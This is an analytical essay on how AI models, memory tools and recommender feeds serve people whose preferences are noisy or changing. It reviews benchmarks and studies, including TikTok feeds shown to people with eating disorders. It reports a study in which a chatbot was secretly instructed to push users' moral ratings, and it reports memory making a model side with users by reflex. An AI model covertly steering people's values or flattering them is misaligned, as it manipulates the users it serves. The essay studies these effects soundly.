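The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. With a network based on the Bradley–Terry formula, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A second type of network gave a similar result. The two groups that were stable on only one measure had error rates about 11 points below those of the least stable group.

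The researchers also fine-tuned a single language model, GPT-2, on half of everybody's choices. This shared model made more errors than the personal networks in all four groups. The gap between the most and least stable groups narrowed to 5 points, because the most stable people lost 11 points more than the least stable did. A newer, larger model would have had the same problem, because the training data didn't identify who had made each choice.

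Part of the 16-point gap comes from the study's design. The researchers sorted people by the same choices that the networks had to predict. Repeated cases made up a fifth of each session, so copies of one case probably ended up in both the training and the test data, which would make people who always repeat an answer look easier to predict. The overall score for model stability also adds up comparisons between successive sessions. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, someone who did three sessions could count as unstable merely for having two comparisons instead of four, and the network would have had less data about that person.

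Much of the remaining gap is probably a difference in noise floors. Suppose the most stable people depart from their usual answer 5% of the time and the least stable 20% of the time. A perfect model would predict the usual answer every time, yet its error rate would still be 15 percentage points higher for the least stable group. These figures are illustrative but plausible given the 6–20% range.

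To test whether the models went out of date, the researchers also trained the Bradley–Terry network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased significantly with the number of choices since training in three of the four tests, but the increase was small. If the regressions use natural logarithms, each doubling of the number of choices since training added between 0.2 and 1.6 points to this group's error rate, compared with 0.1 to 0.8 points for the most stable group. The gap between the groups was already 6 to 16 points at the first choice after training. Outdated preferences therefore seem to explain much less of the disadvantage than noise does, at least over a few days.

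Inconsistent people could also lose influence. A hospital that wanted a rule for allocating kidneys would presumably pool many people's choices. If one participant picks patient A 95% of the time and another picks patient B 80% of the time, 57.5% of their pooled choices favour A, so a rule that follows the majority picks A. This may be fair if the second person cares less about the outcome, but not if they care just as much and answer less consistently.

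### Comparing a model with a person's own consistency

One way to allow for noise is to divide a model's accuracy by how often people repeat their own answers. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this for a language model that simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours. The language model then read the transcript and predicted that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey. Participants answered the questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

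The simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own, so

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

The correction can eliminate a large gap in a model's accuracy between two people. Suppose a model correctly predicts 85% of Ruth's answers and 68% of Sam's. Two weeks later, Ruth repeats 95% of her answers and Sam repeats 76% of his. Dividing the model's accuracy by the repeat rate gives 0.89 for both, so by this measure the model serves them equally well.

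However, a perfect model can agree with Sam more often than he agrees with himself, because his answers are noisy and its predictions needn't be. Suppose every question has two options and Sam picks his favourite with the same probability, m, each time. Two of his answers match if he picks the favourite twice or the other option twice:

self-agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

If Sam's self-agreement is 76%, m is 86%, so a model that always predicted his favourite would be right 86% of the time. The limit for Ruth is 97%. Noise then accounts for 11 of the 17 points between them, and a better model could remove the other 6. If Sam instead has a firm view on about half the questions and answers the rest at random, his limit is 76%, and noise can explain the whole gap. Most people are probably somewhere between these two cases. Correlations need a similar adjustment. *Non-identifiability of Explanations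 from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the square root of people's reliability as the limit, so a reliability of 0.64 would allow a correlation of up to 0.8.

A more serious problem is that the correction treats every change of mind as noise. Suppose Tom had answered questions about food in February, before he gave up meat, and again in April. A model that repeated his February answers would match his April answers exactly as often as he did, so it would get a perfect score of 1 while still recommending meat. Park and colleagues point out that few attitudes should change in two weeks, so the problem hardly affects their results. Over a year or more, the correction could hide the harm that people whose moral views are changing might suffer. Repeating some questions within the same sitting would give a safer estimate of noise.

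In a later version of their paper, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, better information narrowed the gap in accuracy between political groups. When the model knew only people's demographic details, its accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the groups it predicted best and worst. When it also had interviews and other survey answers, the difference fell to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in the groups' own two-week consistency. The match doesn't prove that noise causes the remaining gap, but it suggests that a better model may have little left to fix.

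### Which changes a system should follow

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. They think the answer depends on whether the change is legitimate. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change legitimate, and it is hard to tell even whether the people in this experiment changed their preferences because they reflected or because they were tired.

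Some people came to rely on fewer facts from one session to the next. Ordinary tiredness doesn't explain this very well, because they usually had a day or two of rest between sessions. Boredom is a better explanation, since it could easily build up over five sessions of the same task.

Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with stable answers, whom the models predicted best, showed a larger mismatch between their ratings and their choices than those whose answers changed. They reported using more facts than their choices reflected. They don't seem to have decided that the other facts were irrelevant, so the simpler rule looks more like a shortcut than a considered preference. The evidence is weak because the difference was borderline significant and didn't appear in participants' rankings of the facts or their written explanations.

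People who kept weighing many facts are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case a system should keep asking. Or they may judge each case on its merits, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow their current choices and point out the inconsistencies. Some inconsistencies need no correction. If two patients have equally strong claims, choosing one on Monday and the other on Thursday is no worse than drawing lots.

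I think the most useful follow-up would be to show people their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by and why. A person might say they were rushing, which is a reason to ignore the rushed answer, or that they hadn't thought about the children, which is a reason to follow the newer one.

### Leaving a religion or giving up meat

The kidney experiment is much better evidence about noise than about moral transition. Even participants who completed all five sessions took only a little over eight days on average. They were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and many had probably never thought about the question before. Someone who leaves a religion gives up a view they have held for years, often with some harm to their family life, and may take years to do so.

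The measures would also misclassify a participant who changed her mind about a case after the second session and never wavered again. She would have given one answer four times and the other six times, for a response stability of 0.6. She would look as unstable as someone who was guessing, although a model could soon learn her new preference.

About 35% of US adults have left the religious affiliation they grew up with, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested how 20 language models respond to someone considering such a change. A simulated user said they had belonged to one faith, or none, all their life and now felt drawn to another. The test covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 affiliations, and another model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly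 encouraging).

Every model supported some changes of faith more than the reverse change. On average, Anthropic's models discouraged changes and all the others encouraged them. Across the models, the odds that a model encouraged someone to leave their faith or atheism were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and about twice as high for atheists. Israelsen and colleagues accept that some differences may have good reasons, such as how much a religion demands of its members. They didn't measure whether the replies influenced anyone. Still, two people who are equally unsure about their faith could get different amounts of encouragement from the same assistant. The simulated users had no chat history, so the test doesn't show whether an assistant that remembered someone's old faith would hold them to it.

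*Recommended Selves* (2026) uses an invented example to show how an outdated feed might affect someone whose views have changed. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself progressive, but her social media feed still shows her posts for conservative women. She starts to wonder whether she behaves like a conservative, then makes more effort to spend time with progressive friends. Outdated recommendations could therefore strengthen a change as well as hold it back. They could also mislead her, since she might take the feed as evidence of who she really is when it mostly reflects old clicks.

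A chatbot can also change people's moral views. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Without telling participants, the researchers instructed a chatbot to argue for a lower rating if a participant's first rating was above five and a higher one if it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, average ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 where the chatbot argued for leniency. Where it argued for strictness, they had risen from 3.2 to 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to that result. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

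Response noise alone would push high ratings down and low ratings up when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that their further analyses rule this out. The neutral condition is a weak check for noise, because its ratings averaged 5.4, near the middle of the scale, where noise would cause little overall movement. If the effect is real, a short catch-up time isn't always good for the user, because a system that adapted at once would reinforce a view that a chatbot had just talked someone into.

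No published study seems to have followed people through a real moral change and measured how well an AI system served them before, during and after it. Simulated people are a poor substitute. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), real people with more extreme initial attitudes changed them less, while AI simulations of the same people showed the opposite pattern. Simulations can also produce changes of mind that never happened. With one of the two language models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, standard simulated respondents crossed the midpoint about twice as often as real ones.

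Suitable data on real people already exist. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses a Dutch panel in which the same households repeatedly answer questions about religion, politics and social values, and tests whether language models can predict 6,276 members' answers from their earlier ones. Researchers could pick out the members who left a religion and didn't return, and match them with members who stayed but had answered other questions equally consistently. They could then give a model one more year of answers at a time and count how many years it took to stop predicting the old faith. This would distinguish people who have changed from people who answer inconsistently, though it wouldn't show how a commercial assistant treats those who have changed.

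## Tests of AI assistants that remember their users

People often tell an assistant things that reveal a change of mind, whereas a video feed has to infer one from clicks. If Tom mentioned in April that he had been reading about pig farms and could no longer bring himself to eat bacon, a friend would stop suggesting brisket. Researchers have built several tests of whether language models draw such conclusions, nearly all of which use simulated users.

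### A changed preference among five answers

HorizonBench contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Li and colleagues calibrated it with their 13-week survey. Each user has a six-month history of conversations with an assistant, which averages about 4,300 messages and is as long as a 400-page book. Language models wrote these conversations from a hidden record of what the user preferred at each point. Occasionally, a life event changes two to five related preferences in the record. The user tells the assistant about the event but not the new preferences, although some of these show up in later conversations.

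The model under test then receives a new request and five possible replies, and has to pick the reply that best fits the user's current preferences. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she talks about a breakup and says she likes being comforted with stories and imagery. A fire then damages the restaurant, the community helps rebuild it, and she wins a national heritage award. By November, according to the hidden record, she wants step-by-step plans instead. In December she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for "a confidence jolt". The five possible replies are a story about an advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, three steps for the debate, some questions to reflect on, a list of quick tips, and sympathy. The three steps are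 the correct choice, and the story matches her outdated preference. The distinctions can be fine, since a friend might well have offered the quick tips and she would probably have been happy with them.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most released in 2024 or 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

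That gap is small compared with how hard the test was overall. Even when nothing had changed, the models picked a wrong reply 72% of the time, so they served users with stable preferences almost as poorly. However, the average may understate the problem for good models, because models that are close to guessing have little accuracy to lose. The five most accurate models had an average gap of 4.2 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest, at 6.9.

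If the models' errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would have been the outdated preference. The actual figure was 29.2%, but most of the excess comes from the questions written by OpenAI's o3, one of three language models that generated the test. On those questions, 38.2% of errors were the outdated preference. On the other two models' questions, which make up three-quarters of the test, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%, close to chance. The accuracy gap hardly varied between the three sets of questions. The evidence that models do slightly worse after a preference changes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fall back on the old preference.

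The gap widened to 5.7 points in a version with shorter histories, where the preference had last come up no more than two weeks earlier, so long histories don't explain it. More evidence of the new preference didn't reliably help. In two of the three question sets, models were less accurate when the new preference had come up more often than the old one (21.5% against 29.2%, and 20.8% against 34.4%). Histories in which a preference comes up often may differ in other ways, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that an assistant will learn the new preference if the user just keeps talking to it.

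Li and colleagues chose questions in a way that makes the scores look worse than everyday performance. They kept only the 9.4% of candidate questions that five language models all got wrong without seeing the history. This removed questions that common sense could answer, but it also favoured questions whose correct reply looks unlikely. As a result, a model can score below chance, and 52.8% doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.5 misjudges half of ordinary requests. When the researchers also accepted questions that only three of the five models had got wrong, average accuracy rose by 12 points. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences stayed about the same, at 2.5 points.

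A bigger limitation is that the users are simulated. A language model decided how Mei Ling would react to her experiences, and another restaurant owner might have wanted more comfort after a fire, not less. Li and colleagues checked 60 questions by giving three people the old preference and the conversation about the event. At least two of the three picked the intended new preference 87% of the time, so people can infer most of the changes. But asking which preference describes someone *after* an event hints that something changed.

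HorizonBench also includes far more changes in preference than ordinary life seems to. Changed preferences account for 59% of its questions, while in the survey of real people, fewer than a fifth of the experiences were followed by large shifts. An assistant that kept to the old preference unless it had strong evidence of a change would do better with most real users than on HorizonBench.

### What one sentence adds

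Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences, varying how much of the history the models saw. In one version, they had the user state the new preference in a sentence added to the conversation about the life event.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
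| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help, so the models mainly struggled to work out what the evidence implied, rather than to find it. Adding a sentence that named the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that conveyed the preference without naming it worked almost as well, which suggests the models weren't just matching words.

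Newer models are not uniformly better at questions about changed preferences. Gemini 4 Argon did well compared with Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 51.3% of all these questions correctly, though the samples differ. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the average of the older models and picked the wrong reply about half the time even when the user had stated the change.

Memory tools didn't solve the problem. Many of them search the history for the messages most similar to the user's request and show the model only those. This can miss the life event behind a changed preference, since a message about a restaurant fire doesn't resemble a request for a confidence boost. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 ten selected messages instead of the full history, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the selection method. A keyword search found the conversation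 about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. With Mem0, a tool that extracts facts from conversations as they happen, GPT-4.1 was 19.9% accurate, compared with 19.3% with the full history.

The models did worse when they took notes, even though the researchers had told them to record any preference that changed and why. If a model misses a change when it writes its notes, it probably won't discover it later, because the notes omit the remark that hinted at it.

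If announcing a change helps this much, people who can't or don't announce one are at a disadvantage. Tom can tell his assistant that he has given up meat, but a fourteen-year-old may not have noticed that her tastes are shifting, and someone who is becoming depressed may not see that as a change in what they want. A person who is losing their faith may not want to leave a written record of it. People with stable preferences never need to announce anything. Nobody has measured how often real users don't mention a change, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

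### Memories that go out of date

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work later says they have broken a leg.

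Each scenario comes with three questions. For the cyclist, one asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes that they do and asks for a bike maintenance plan. The last just asks for a commuting plan for the week, which is closest to how people use an assistant.

Most models did badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 55.2% correct overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Four of the five existing memory tools scored below 10%. Chao and colleagues then built their own tool, CUPMem. When new information arrives, CUPMem searches for older notes that the information might affect, including notes on linked subjects, and marks the outdated ones as history. It raised the score of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

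| Correct responses | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, same fact | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, linked fact | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, linked fact | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem, same fact | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMem, linked fact | 89% | 75% | 43% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually identify that a fact was out of date, but it often failed to apply this. CUPMem's lead comes mostly from requests that assume the old fact, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on neutral requests. Going along with a request that assumes the old fact isn't always a mistake, since a user who asks for a maintenance plan because they ride every day may have recovered from whatever had stopped them riding. Every scenario contains a change, so a tool that discarded old notes too readily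 would lose nothing on this test but would annoy users who hadn't changed.

LightMem, the best of the existing tools, found the old note affected by new information in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. When someone later asked a question, it usually retrieved both the old and new versions, with the old one ranked first.

Many of these scenarios are easier than a change of mind. A broken leg rules out cycling for a while, but many people who read about pig farms go on eating brisket.

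An earlier test, PersonaMem (2025), follows users whose profiles change over several sessions. Its successor, PersonaMem-v2, includes requests to forget a preference. Li and colleagues report that models were less accurate on changing preferences than on fixed ones in PersonaMem-v2 too. But neither test always offers the old preference as an answer, so readers can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model used the old preference or missed what the user said.

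*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in three parts, one of which, PersonaMem-Evo, covers preferences that change several times in a row. Agents averaged 39.6% across all three parts, but the other two are about software, so the average is weak evidence of how well agents handle changing preferences. The paper criticizes most existing memory tools for keeping only the latest version of a fact and losing the earlier one, along with the reason it changed. That suits someone like Tom, whose change is permanent, but not someone whose preferences fluctuate. If a coffee drinker asks for tea during a cold, a tool that overwrites "coffee" with "tea" will be wrong again within a week.

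The researchers' remedy, EvoMem, logs each change, with the old version, the new one and the reason. It raised average scores by only 1.5 points, and the share of complete sequences that agents got right by 3.7 points. *PACMI* (2026) also keeps outdated memories as history, and rechecks the memories that depended on them. If Tom's assistant did this, marking its note about brisket as outdated would also lead it to reconsider its list of his favourite restaurants.

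### Memory tools that report larger gains

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to label each memory it writes with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. On PersonaMem-v2, two assistants using these memories reached 53.7% and 48.4% accuracy, 4.8 and 4.6 points higher than with the best competing memory tool. Both were even more accurate when they read the full history, but this took about 60 times as much text.

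The gain seems to come mainly from choosing memories that bear on the user's request, rather than from keeping up with changes. When Lu and colleagues retrained the tool without any examples of updating a memory, accuracy barely changed, going from 53.7% to 54.4% with one assistant and from 48.4% to 47.3% with the other. When they hid the user's request from the tool, accuracy fell to about 40% and 34%.

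Small, constructed tests suggest a more specific weakness in handling preferences that users withdraw without replacing. When a simulated user had replaced one preference with another, both assistants answered correctly in nine cases out of ten. When the user had only withdrawn a preference, one assistant was right in one case out of ten and the other in two, although the memory marked the preference as withdrawn every time. Ten cases are very few, but the difference is large. People who stop drinking or gambling may be in this position, because they may not have replaced what they gave up.

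Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, replaced similarity with a measure of how useful each past message is as evidence:

value of a message = log P(right answer | request and message) − log P(right answer | request)

A message scores zero if it leaves the probability of the right answer unchanged, even if it closely resembles the request. In the researchers' example, someone asks for a recommendation, and a similarity search returns old remarks about creativity. The new measure instead selects a message showing that the user recently took up recording nature sounds. Because the right answer isn't known in advance, the researchers trained a model to predict which messages would score well.

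The method averaged 84.9% on four tests, compared with 65.6% for the best competing tool and 64.1% for using the full history. The gain is large, but only one of the four tests, PersonaMem, is built around profiles that change. The researchers also trained the method on other questions from the same tests, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with their style. Good results on HorizonBench, where the useful message may be about an event such as a fire, would be more convincing.

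### Passing states and lasting traits

People also come across differently from one situation to the next without having changed their minds. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people, each post in a different forum, and had a language model score them on 26 psychological traits, such as neuroticism and willingness to take risks. They attribute about 74% of the variance in scores to differences between posts by the same person, and 26% to lasting differences between people. On this view, an assistant that stores a fixed profile of each user misses most of this variation.

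The 74% is weak evidence for that view. As *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes, it includes measurement noise, and noise might account for nearly all of it. Averages of three random scores still vary, with a third of the variance of single scores. If the researchers didn't correct for this, completely random scores would give lasting differences a share of

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%

Harry and colleagues report shares for individual traits that range from 25% to 31%, and they acknowledge that sampling error inflates these figures. They also scored each post by two methods, and the two scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. They argue that the variation isn't noise because posts differed in expected ways, such as showing more neuroticism in a forum about suicide. This shows that some of the variation is real, but not that most of it is.

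They also had GPT-4o and two smaller models answer 127 questions after reading a description of the user, such as "distressed and vulnerable" or "driven and assertive". Adding a description changed the answers somewhat, but the choice of description made little difference. That may be right for the 77 questions from an international opinion survey, since an answer about world affairs shouldn't depend on the user's mood. It is harder to defend when someone in distress asks for advice. These models are older, and newer ones may adapt better.

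Reward models, which developers use to steer training, did react to the descriptions, but in opposite directions. When the researchers added a description of a distressed user, one reward model scored the same answers 0.76 standard deviations higher and another scored them 1.12 lower. Depending on which model they chose, developers could unintentionally end up with assistants that treat distressed people quite differently.

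### Stored facts in the wrong place

An assistant can also apply a stored preference where it doesn't belong. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models stored preferences, such as for jokes and emojis, and had them write formal messages, for instance to a tax official. GPT-5.2 applied unsuitable preferences in 41% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 86%. Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut these rates to 22% and 13%, and they still applied suitable preferences nearly as often as before.

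Stored facts can affect the substance of an answer as well as its tone. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 questions to test for irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and excessive agreement with the user. Adding a memory tool lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. Part of this drop is inevitable, because a model without memory has no personal facts to misuse.

More worryingly, memory made GPT-4o-mini more likely to automatically take the user's side in moral and social dilemmas. Its score for avoiding this fell from 83 out of 100 without memory to between 43 and 51 with it. If a user is reconsidering their moral views, an assistant might therefore keep agreeing with the old views it has stored. Hu and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they gave their users fixed profiles.

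An assistant that relies on an old mental health label can miss a new problem. *MemEvoBench* (2026) calls this "historical label fixation" and gives the example of a user with a record of anxiety who now sleeps little without feeling tired and has bursts of fast talking and productivity followed by crashes. The user asks only for more of the usual coping strategies, and an assistant that relied on the anxiety label would provide them. But the new symptoms could be signs of mania, which needs different care.

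*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how assistants treat someone after a crisis. The researchers built simulated users from chat histories that 22 people had donated. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that had a memory. Halfway through, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Some users never mentioned the crisis again. Others returned to it and either recovered, stalled, wavered between progress and hopelessness, or seemed better while still in distress. The researchers worked with mental health professionals to judge whether the assistant's advice suited the user's stage of recovery.

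The assistant's advice was badly timed more often after a crisis than in comparable stretches of conversation without one, mainly because it recommended next steps too early, especially to users whose recovery had stalled. Less often, its advice lagged behind the user's recovery. The results therefore only partly support the concern that an assistant will keep treating people as if they were still in crisis. When users brought the crisis up again, premature advice became less common, but lagging advice did not.

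The assistant rarely gave plainly harmful advice. More often it left out steps that clinicians would expect, such as following up later or planning what to do next. When and how often it made recommendations also depended on how the user wrote, so a reserved user and a wordy one with the same needs could get different support.

Min and colleagues ran 14,256 simulations, but these provide less evidence than the number suggests. They made 72 versions of each of the 22 people by varying their tone and knowledge of health, then ran each version through three scripted crises under three conditions. A single assistant, built on Google's open model Gemma 4, gave all the advice. Reviewers found the simulated messages as true to each persona as the real ones, but that doesn't show that the simulations recovered as the real people would.

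## Deployed platforms: eating disorders, gambling and crisis

Some people with eating disorders, gambling problems or depression say that feeds and advertising have harmed them. Any such harm may have little to do with changing preferences, because a compulsion can be among a person's most stable traits. A recommender can easily learn the habits of someone who has dieted compulsively for six years or who bets every night, and it may harm them because it predicts their behavior so well.

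This rival explanation has different implications from the idea that systems fail people who change.

| | A stable compulsion | A preference that has changed |
|---|---|---|
| When the harmful content arrives | While the person is still acting on the compulsion | After the person has stopped or tried to stop |
| How well the system predicts clicks | Well | Badly, until it catches up |
| Whether faster learning would help | No | Yes |

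Both explanations can apply to the same person. Accurate predictions might harm a gambler for years, and outdated ones might harm him in the month after he stops.

### What TikTok shows people with eating disorders

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia nervosa, with those of 49 healthy people. TikTok delivered 1.03 million videos to them in a month, or about 11,000 each. The people with eating disorders received more videos about appearance, about dieting and about exercise, and more pro-disorder videos, which encourage disordered eating.

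The comparison can't show what caused the difference. TikTok chooses videos largely from how a person has behaved on the app, so someone who was already ill may have shaped the feed by lingering on diet videos. The feed may also have made some people's illness worse, and the two effects could have reinforced each other. The groups might also have differed in other ways, such as their interest in fitness. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to follow people from before they became ill, or alter the feeds of a randomly chosen half of participants.

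Counting likes wouldn't settle the question either, because these feeds also respond to how long people watch. A user who has never liked a diet video can still end up with a feed full of them.

Whatever the cause, the comparison gives no evidence that the feeds were out of date. The participants were ill at the time, and the videos matched their illness. A system that adapted instantly to every change would presumably have shown them similar videos, so this result fits the compulsion explanation better.

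A later study, *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the amounts. The researchers asked 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders to request their data from TikTok and share it, then sorted a month of videos by hashtag. The participants were aged 16 to 38, and nearly all were women.

The average participant received 5,871 videos. Of these, 139 had recovery hashtags and 39 had pro-disorder ones, a little over one a day. Half the participants received 13 or fewer pro-disorder videos, but a few heavily exposed people pulled the average up. In the most extreme case, such videos made up 20% of the feed. These counts are probably too low, because many creators use coded tags or none at all, although the software did look for deliberate misspellings. The counts also exclude the roughly 25% of identified videos that had both kinds of hashtag.

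Participants who received more pro-disorder videos did not have more severe symptoms. This seems to conflict with the 2024 study, which the researchers cite as evidence of a link between such videos and severity. But a sample in which everyone has a diagnosis covers a narrower range of symptoms, which makes any link harder to detect. The sample was also small, and the researchers calculate that they had a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.4 or more.

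The two studies may not be independent. Both included 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia, and they share a lead researcher. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had studied two separate groups of patients.

### Recovery and illness in the same feed

Changes of mind should matter most in recovery, because someone who decides to recover hopes the change will last. In the 2026 study, people who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more pro-disorder videos. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after the researchers controlled for how much each person used TikTok.

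One likely reason is that a feed responds more to a video's subject than to the side it takes. Suppose that Maya, an invented user with anorexia, starts treatment. She stops watching the videos that used to make her want to eat less and looks for recovery stories instead. If many people watch both kinds of video, collaborative filtering will treat the two kinds as similar, so her change of mind will look like the same strong interest in eating disorders as before.

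The average feed had 28 pro-disorder videos for every 100 recovery videos. If the same ratio held as Maya's feed adapted, every 100 recovery videos she gained would come with 28 pro-disorder videos she was trying to avoid. The ratio comes from comparing different people, so it may not describe what happens when one person changes.

Maya's problem doesn't fit either column of the table. Her preferences have changed, so a stable compulsion can't fully explain it. But faster learning wouldn't help her, because the system would respond sooner to her new behaviour and still misread it in the same way. Tom's change is easier for a recommender to handle because it can distinguish lentils from brisket.

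The correlation may also exist because some participants, all of whom still had an eating disorder, chose to watch both kinds of video. The researchers didn't examine which kind came first. They do cite Golbeck, who found that the image-sharing site Pinterest recommended disorder-reinforcing posts after users had viewed recovery posts. That is better evidence about the order, though from a different platform.

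Even recovery hashtags don't reliably lead to recovery content. For the other half of their 2026 study, Griffiths and colleagues took the top 25 posts under each of ten recovery hashtags, using a private browser window that wasn't logged in to TikTok. Half of the 250 posts contained material that reinforces eating disorders, such as before-and-after comparisons, calorie counts or a romantic portrayal of the illness. About 58% contained a genuine recovery message, so at least 8% contained both.

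"Half" is a rough figure, because one researcher did most of the coding and the method is meant to identify themes, not to measure how common they are. However, an earlier study of 241 recovery posts found elements of diet culture in 44% of them. Hashtags would therefore be an unreliable way for a feed to find what Maya wants, even if its model of her preferences were exactly right.

Removing the worst videos wouldn't fully solve the problem either. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) describes relevant material ranging from openly pro-disorder videos to socially normal dieting and fitness content. A gym routine that is harmless to most viewers could be bad for Maya in June. To avoid showing it to her, the system would need to know something about her as well as about the video.

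People with eating disorders describe similar experiences. Researchers at Loughborough, Bristol and Melbourne universities interviewed 31 adults in the UK who had, or used to have, an eating disorder. According to Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, participants looked for material on recovery and well-being but got drawn into runs of weight-loss and beauty videos. Some felt "bombarded" with diet and fitness adverts after engaging with posts about eating disorders. The lead researcher, Paula Saukko, writes that diet posts kept appearing even when people were trying to follow recovery content.

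Many of the same people found the platforms useful. They got practical advice on recovery, and some saved supportive messages for difficult moments. They also blocked accounts, unfollowed people and reported adverts. A feed that dropped the whole subject would protect them from the harmful videos but also take away the ones they came for.

Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, also interviewed 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experience of disordered eating. Some said that after they watched one recovery video, their feeds showed them a stream of harmful ones. This is what we would expect from Maya's case, but the evidence is people's memories of their feeds, and distressing videos are easier to remember than dull ones.

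Saukko accepts in *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content* that the Loughborough interviews don't show that social media causes eating disorders or that particular content leads to relapse. The interviews also can't separate the two explanations in the table, because they combine people who are ill now with people who used to be. Both groups might complain about diet videos in the same words, but only a recovered person's complaint would be evidence of an outdated preference. Even then, the platform might have recommended the videos because of her age and sex rather than her history.

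### Adverts for a former self

Some people see content that belongs to an earlier part of their lives. Gak and colleagues (2022) studied weight-loss advertising shown to people with a history of disordered eating, and Pinter and colleagues (2019) studied people who came across ex-partners in their feeds. The ex-partner case is perhaps the better test of whether systems fail people who change. Advertisers show weight-loss products to many women, whatever their history, but a man's ex-girlfriend appears in his feed because of something specific in his past. Even then, if he looks at her profile every night, the feed could be responding to his current interest.

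Pregnancy loss is a clearer case. Suppose a woman spends three months reading about prams and cots and then miscarries. The record of her interests is accurate, and her reading was not compulsive. But the adverts for cots she now sees are based on a preference that ended in a day, and the system cannot detect the change unless she reports it or her behaviour reveals it.

Her case also shows a weakness in measuring catch-up time by counting interactions. A woman who avoids anything to do with babies may give the system very little to learn from, so its estimate can stay almost unchanged for weeks. The system would do better to treat her inactivity as evidence, but many expectant mothers also stop browsing for a fortnight. A system that had worked out her due date could make things worse by showing her newborn clothes in the month the baby would have been born.

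Interviews can establish that people have experiences like these and how much they hurt, but not how common they are, because people who were never upset by an advert are unlikely to volunteer. Interviews also can't easily show that the adverts changed when the person did.

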